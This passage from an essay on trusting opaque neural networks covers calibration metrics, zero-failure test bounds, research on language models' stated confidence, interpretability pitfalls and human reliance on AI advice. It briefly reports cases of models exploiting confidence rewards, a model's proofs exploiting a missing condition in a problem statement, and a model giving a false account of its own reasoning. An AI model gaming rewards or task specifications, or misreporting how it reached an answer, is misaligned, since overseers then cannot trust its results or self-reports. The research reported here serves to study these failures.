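- there must be an explanation, which includes something like a law, a cause or a mechanism;
- the explanation must be correct, at least in its main points;
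- the scientists must accept it;
- they must be able to reason with it;
- they must have good grounds for accepting it.

His main example is a set of 32 networks that forecast the weather almost as well as a leading conventional model. One can write a network's forecast as the conclusion of an argument with two premises. The first is that the weather now has certain measured values, and the second is that later weather depends on those values in the way the network computes. But the second premise amounts to the claim that the network's function is right, without specifying a law or a cause. The function may contain one, but the scientists cannot tell, so they have no particular explanation to accept or reason with.

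A conventional weather simulation, like a neural network, can be too complicated for anyone to follow. But Beisbart argues that the simulation's forecasts have an explanation because its programmers built it from known laws of fluid motion, even if a particular user could not give that explanation. People can train a neural network without knowing any such laws.

He considers a weaker kind of acceptance, in which scientists trust that the network contains the right explanation without knowing what it is. He compares this to trusting that a friend knows where a party is. Such trust can be reasonable, but the person who has it still doesn't know how to get there. A long record of accurate forecasts supports the claim that the network's function is right, but scientists can accept that claim without knowing why the function is right.

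Researchers have sometimes found a scientific law inside a trained network. Beisbart discusses a 2023 study in which a network trained on the orbits of the solar system yielded Newton's law of gravitation. Its designers had made its connections represent forces between pairs of bodies and had built in two of Newton's laws of motion. He calls this "explanation in, explanation out". The orbit network of Vafa and colleagues had no such structure. It predicted positions almost perfectly, but the force formulas fitted to its outputs were wrong. This is good evidence for Beisbart's warning that accurate prediction does not show that a network contains the explanation.

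Sullivan and Beisbart disagree less than it first appears, because Beisbart accepts that scientists can use opaque networks to find information that helps explain a phenomenon, as part of a wider investigation. A network that predicts an illness from blood tests might show that the tests contain a signal nobody had noticed, and doctors could then look for its cause. Sullivan would count this as progress in understanding the illness. Beisbart would say the network has provided a clue, and that understanding comes when someone finds the cause and can say what would happen if it were removed.

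## How far to trust the outputs

A scientist can treat a network's prediction as a clue and look for the cause. A doctor seeing a patient often has to act on the prediction or ignore it, and may have little to go on except the confidence score displayed next to it. How far the doctor can trust that score depends on how well calibrated the network is.

### Calibration error and its blind spots

Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers, and average the gaps:

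ECE = sum over bins of (share of all answers in the bin) × |share right − average confidence|

For example, a model might have these results on 100 questions:

| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 (80%) | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 70% | 30 | 21 (70%) | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 20 | 16 (80%) | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The ECE is 0.09, so the model's confidence is off by nine percentage points on average. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0.

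A model with useless confidence can also have an ECE of 0. The model in the table got 77 answers right, so if it had stated 77 per cent confidence every time, its confidence would have matched its accuracy. But as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, that confidence would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The AUC, used earlier for the pneumonia models, here measures how often a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, and constant confidence gives only 0.5. The Brier score is the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Constant confidence of 77 per cent gives a Brier score of 0.18, while full confidence in every right answer and none in any wrong one would give 0.

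Opposite errors can also cancel out. Suppose a model assigns 80 per cent confidence to its answers on easy questions, which it always gets right, and on an equal number of hard questions, which it gets right 60 per cent of the time. Its accuracy across the bin is 80 per cent, so the ECE is 0, even though its confidence is too low on the easy questions and too high on the hard ones.

Rare inputs hardly affect any of these averages. Suppose one kind of input comes up once in three million cases, and a network always answers it wrongly with 97 per cent confidence, much as the 15 puzzle network did on nearly solved boards. These errors add at most 0.97 / 3,000,000, or about 0.0000003, to the ECE. A test on 3,000 random inputs would almost certainly include no such case.

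### What a test without failures shows

Even when a system passes every test, we can estimate how often it might fail. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance drops to 5 per cent when np = ln 20, or about 3. A system with a failure rate above 3/n would therefore pass all n tests less than 5 per cent of the time, so 3/n is an upper bound on the failure rate at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

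With 300 successes and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 per cent, and with 3,000 it is 0.1 per cent. Lowering it to one in three million would take nine million tests without a failure.

This rule requires no knowledge of how the system works, but the test cases must be independent and come from the same source as the cases the system will handle later. Ten photographs of the same patient provide less evidence than ten photographs of different patients. The rule also does not cover an opponent who searches for failures, which is how amateurs came to beat KataGo.

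The bound also applies to the average over everyone in the test. If a model makes no mistakes on 3,000 patients, and 30 of them are pregnant, the bound for pregnant patients is 3/30, or 10 per cent.

### Do language models know when they are right?

Users can ask a language model to state its confidence even when they have no access to its internal probabilities. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with accuracy in 11 models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88 per cent confidence but were right 79 per cent of the time. They were overconfident on difficult logic questions but underconfident on easier questions about science and reading passages.

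To vary difficulty without changing the type of question, the researchers had the models predict the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age. The models also gave the probability that each prediction was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the true probabilities from official US life tables. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2 per cent, but the true probability was 9.6 per cent. For wide ranges, the models tended to be underconfident.

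People show the same pattern. A simple explanation is that confidence follows difficulty only loosely, so it doesn't fall enough on hard questions or rise enough on easy ones. Models that reasoned before answering were better calibrated on this task, with an average expected calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the others.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models, some of them newer, on 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25 per cent confidence would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. The researchers also report that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, but its Brier score was the same as that of the winner, Claude Opus 4.6, to three decimal places (0.103). The five models are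 better evidence that accuracy and calibration can come apart.

How far a stated confidence can be trusted sometimes depends mostly on the model. In a chart-reading test in Sánchez's *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98 per cent, but GPT-5.6 was right 97 per cent of the time and Gemini 84 per cent. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that in five of six leading models, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. That paper tested a single narrow task, judging the age of a text's author, so the result may not hold for other subjects.

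Research mathematics gives a more mixed picture. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50 per cent chance of solving. It estimated its chance for each one and then spent about three weeks on them. The researchers excluded 13 problems, mostly because someone had already solved them or the question was unclear. The results for the other 87 were:

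| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model's estimates implied that it would solve about 54 problems, but it solved nine. Although the expected calibration error was 0.513, the AUC was 0.71, so the estimates still helped to rank the problems. The model rated 17 problems at 75 per cent or higher, and these included four of the nine it solved. A mathematician could use the estimates to decide which problem to try first, but not to predict whether the model would solve it.

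The design accounts for part of the gap. If a model's estimates are noisy, choosing problems with high estimates will tend to select those it has overrated. The gap might well have been smaller if someone else had chosen the problems.

### How training and grading change confidence

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) explains why this stage tends to produce calibrated probabilities. If the model gave a whole group of texts too much probability, scaling that probability down would lower the loss, so training should already have done it. The one-weight bird model was calibrated for the same reason, even though it got every exception wrong.

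Calibration does not prevent errors on rare facts. A model cannot work out an unfamiliar birthday from a person's name. Kalai and colleagues prove, for an idealised setting, that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a calibrated model will answer at least roughly 20 per cent of birthday questions incorrectly.

Later training often rewards a model with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is 60 per cent sure then loses nothing by sounding certain. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty based on the Brier score:

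reward = result − (confidence − result)²

Suppose an answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If the model's stated confidence is 100 per cent, its average reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If its stated confidence is 60 per cent, the average reward is 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36, the highest possible for that answer. In general, when the stated confidence equals the chance p that the answer is right, the average reward is p², so choosing the answer most likely to be right also increases the reward.

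Damani and colleagues tested the method on a small language model with 7 billion weights. On the type of question used in training, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.37 with the ordinary reward and 0.03 with the new one, while accuracy was almost the same. On other types, ordinary training raised the ECE from 0.40 to 0.46, while the new method lowered it to 0.21. An error of 21 percentage points is still large, so the good calibration on familiar questions carried over only partly.

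If the penalty were three times as large, a model that was 50 per cent sure of its answer would get an average reward of 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. It could get 0 instead by giving an answer that was certainly wrong and stating zero confidence. Damani and colleagues chose a formula that rules this out, but *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that models exploit some other confidence rewards in practice.

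A model's activations may also contain better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) used linear probes to find a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in the activations. The signal's direction was almost perpendicular to the one that controlled stated confidence, so the two could vary nearly independently. Steering the stated confidence to match the signal improved calibration four- to sevenfold.

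Grading can undo such improvements. Most popular benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses will outscore one that admits uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the cost of an error in advance. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and no answer earns 0, then guessing pays only when

chance of being right > L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, the model should answer only if it is more than 75 per cent sure. The researchers gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 and stated the scoring rule in each prompt. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by not answering.

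They also tried a simple safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Without a stated scoring rule, this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49 to 42 per cent, which would lower its rank on an ordinary leaderboard. But with one point deducted for each wrong answer, the same change raised its score from 0.05 to 0.28.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

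If a network's stated confidence is unreliable, an explanation of how it reached its answer can help justify trusting that answer, but only if the explanation is true. Some methods produce convincing explanations even when there is nothing to explain.

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested so many spots without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. It collects evidence that many methods can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, including probes, maps of the important parts of an input, searches for interpretable features and even some causal methods.

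One of the paper's own experiments used probes on BERT, an older language model, to predict whether a film review was positive. The probes beat random guessing in every layer, but probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights did so well that no layer of the trained model was significantly better. This is possible because the words of a review already contain much of the answer, and random layers preserve some of that information, which a probe can pick up.

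Trained networks did better than random ones in two other tests. Probes predicted parts of speech more accurately from BERT's middle layers than from the random copies. Probes also predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small model called Pythia-160m. Much of this information was present before the first layer, but the final layers contained significantly more of it than random ones did.

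The paper proposes several controls:

- **Compare with networks that lack the supposed mechanism.** Researchers can randomise all the weights, randomise only some layers, or use a partly trained network. If none of 20 random networks scores as well as the real one, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.
- **Report the uncertainty.** The explanation may change with the data, the random starting point or small choices in the analysis.
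- **State the scope of the claim**, such as whether the network only contains some information or also uses it.
- **Report every explanation that fits equally well**, not just one of them.

A tiny network illustrates the last point. Units A and B both copy the input, and the output is on if either unit is on. A circuit with only A or only B reproduces every output of the full network. Switching A on while the input is off distinguishes the full network from the circuit with only B, because the network's output turns on while the circuit's stays off.

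Li and colleagues' study of Othello and Jenner and colleagues' study of chess already meet part of this standard, because both teams compared their probes with probes on an untrained network and tested the effect of changing activations. Their results are therefore unlikely to be dead-salmon artifacts, although other explanations might fit them.

A model's description of its own reasoning is weaker evidence, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it added numbers showed. Even a true explanation may reveal that a model relied on a bad reason, as the asthma rule did. So explanations are more useful for finding reasons to distrust a model than for establishing trust in it.

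### A good record without an explanation

People can predict behaviour from experience, so a network can deserve some trust even if nobody can explain it. *How Can We Trust AI If We Don't Know How It Works*, an essay in Scientific American, argues that trust depends on being able to predict behaviour, and that people cannot predict what an AI system will do because they cannot see why it makes its decisions. But doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works, and they had good reason to trust it because it had relieved pain in a great many patients. By the same argument, a network that has outperformed doctors on thousands of diagnoses deserves some trust.

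Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, rejects this argument for neural networks. He imagines a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up each answer in a huge table of unknown origin. If the program passes 120 tests, Worden argues, we know only that it works for those 120 cases. We trust a pocket calculator because we have a theory of how it multiplies, and the tests support the theory. For a network with billions of weights, we have no theory simple enough to use, so we can't infer anything from its successes about other cases.

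This goes too far, because if someone picked the 120 test cases at random, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 2.5 per cent on the table's error rate for other cases picked the same way, without any theory of the table. Nanda and colleagues also found a short formula that accounts for most of what their small addition network does, which is a counterexample to Worden's claim that it is impossible to construct a usable theory of a neural network. He is right that nobody has anything comparable for large models.

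His argument is stronger for cases unlike those in the test. A random sample of small numbers doesn't show how the table handles large ones, whereas a theory of multiplication covers both. In Sánchez's main experiment, six leading models answered 41 questions about a set of invented financial documents. When they had only the relevant documents, they were right 83 to 89 per cent of the time. With irrelevant documents added, accuracy fell in all six, by between 4 and 18 percentage points, and was between 38 and 71 per cent on questions that required five linked steps. Sánchez warns that some conclusions depend on how the automatic grader marked the answers, and only seven questions had five steps. Still, a buyer who had seen only the results for short questions and relevant documents would have overestimated the models' accuracy under the harder conditions.

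Aspirin's record had a gap of this kind. In the early 1980s, studies linked the drug to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. Neither eighty years of successful use nor Vane's explanation of how aspirin works had revealed the danger, which shows that a sound record and a sound explanation can both miss a rare exception.

Worden accepts that some uses of neural networks may be justified, such as diagnosis better than a doctor's in the same circumstances, or research in which a competent scientist checks the output. He thinks the case for safety in these cases must be based on the whole system, including whatever catches the network's mistakes.

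### Outputs that people can check

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, anyone can test a solution to the 15 puzzle by making the moves, regardless of how the solver found them.

Computer-checked proofs make it possible to verify a model's outputs in research mathematics too. Khaitan and colleagues had the solutions to their open problems written in Lean, a language in which a small program checks that every step follows from the axioms and stated assumptions. The model's overconfidence then wastes time but cannot make a false proof pass.

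People still have to make sure the computer has checked the right statement. Two of the model's answers were correct for the problem as written but exploited a missing condition. In one, setting a constant to zero made an equation trivially true. The researchers did not count these as solutions. Some of the other proofs assume geometric facts that Lean's library cannot yet express. To catch discrepancies, the researchers had one model translate each formal statement back into English and another compare the translation with the original problem. This exposed a missing condition in an early draft. Reading a statement and its assumptions takes far less work than reading the proof, but it still requires expertise.

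If a model gives a patient a 20 per cent risk of dying, that patient's death or survival can't show that the figure was wrong. Checking it requires the outcomes of many similar patients, which take five years to collect for a five-year prognosis. Treatment can also change the outcome, as it did for the pneumonia patients with asthma.

Many everyday outputs fall in between. For these, Sánchez recommends asking for "receipts", which link each claim to the passage that supports it. A person can check a receipt before signing a document, though it does not show why the model gave the answer. A receipt can also leave out something important. If a model accurately quotes a fund's investment limit from an old version of the rules, the receipt will match, and the reader will notice the error only by finding the newer version.

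### How people respond to AI advice

Displaying confidence and explanations helps only if people respond to them appropriately. In an experiment described in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then its explanation. They knew that the AI had been right about 76 per cent of the time. After seeing its answer, they were right 49.8 per cent of the time, so many must have rejected good advice. The explanation did not improve their accuracy, which was 48.8 per cent afterwards, but their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81.

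Participants who were more confident at the start were less likely to adopt an AI answer that contradicted theirs. Each extra point of confidence lowered the odds by about 42 per cent. This would be sensible if confident participants were usually right, but overall accuracy was so low that many of them probably were not.

Explanations had a different effect in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where some participants saw the AI's advice alone and others saw it with an explanation in ordinary language:

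| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overrode the AI when it was wrong | 40.0% | 37.7% |

Overall, people relied on the AI slightly more appropriately with explanations. But the gain came entirely from cases where the AI was right, and the small drop in the second row could be due to chance. The explanations seem to have made the advice more persuasive without making its errors easier to spot. People accepted most of the wrong advice with or without explanations.

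The evidence on displayed confidence is mixed. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. The type of explanation made no difference. In the question-answering study *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the AI's confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched to its answer. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12 per cent. One likely reason is that people can check such evidence for themselves, but can only believe or disbelieve a general explanation.

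### What to ask before relying on an output

Suppose a company offers a clinic a network that classifies skin growths from photographs. The clinic should first ask which outputs its staff can check. A biopsy will settle whether a growth classified as malignant is malignant, but doctors don't normally biopsy a growth that both they and the network classify as benign. The clinic would soon learn about false alarms but might not learn about missed cancers for years, unless it followed up a random sample of the benign results.

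The clinic should then ask whether the company's test photographs came from patients and cameras similar to its own, whether the same version of the network classified them, and whether they included malignant growths next to a ruler, a pen mark or a coloured patch. Even if the network made no mistakes on 300 suitable photographs, its error rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, or 50 errors a year in a clinic that sees 5,000 growths annually. If a type of skin cancer appeared in only ten of the photographs, that is too few to set a useful upper limit on the error rate for that type.

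Before showing doctors the network's confidence, the clinic should check on its own cases whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Any explanations the network gives should point to something in the photograph that a doctor can judge, such as an irregular border.

Finally, the clinic should ask what happens after a mistake. An error rate of 1 per cent may be acceptable if a doctor looks again three months after a false "benign", but the same network may not be safe enough to use if nobody looks again.
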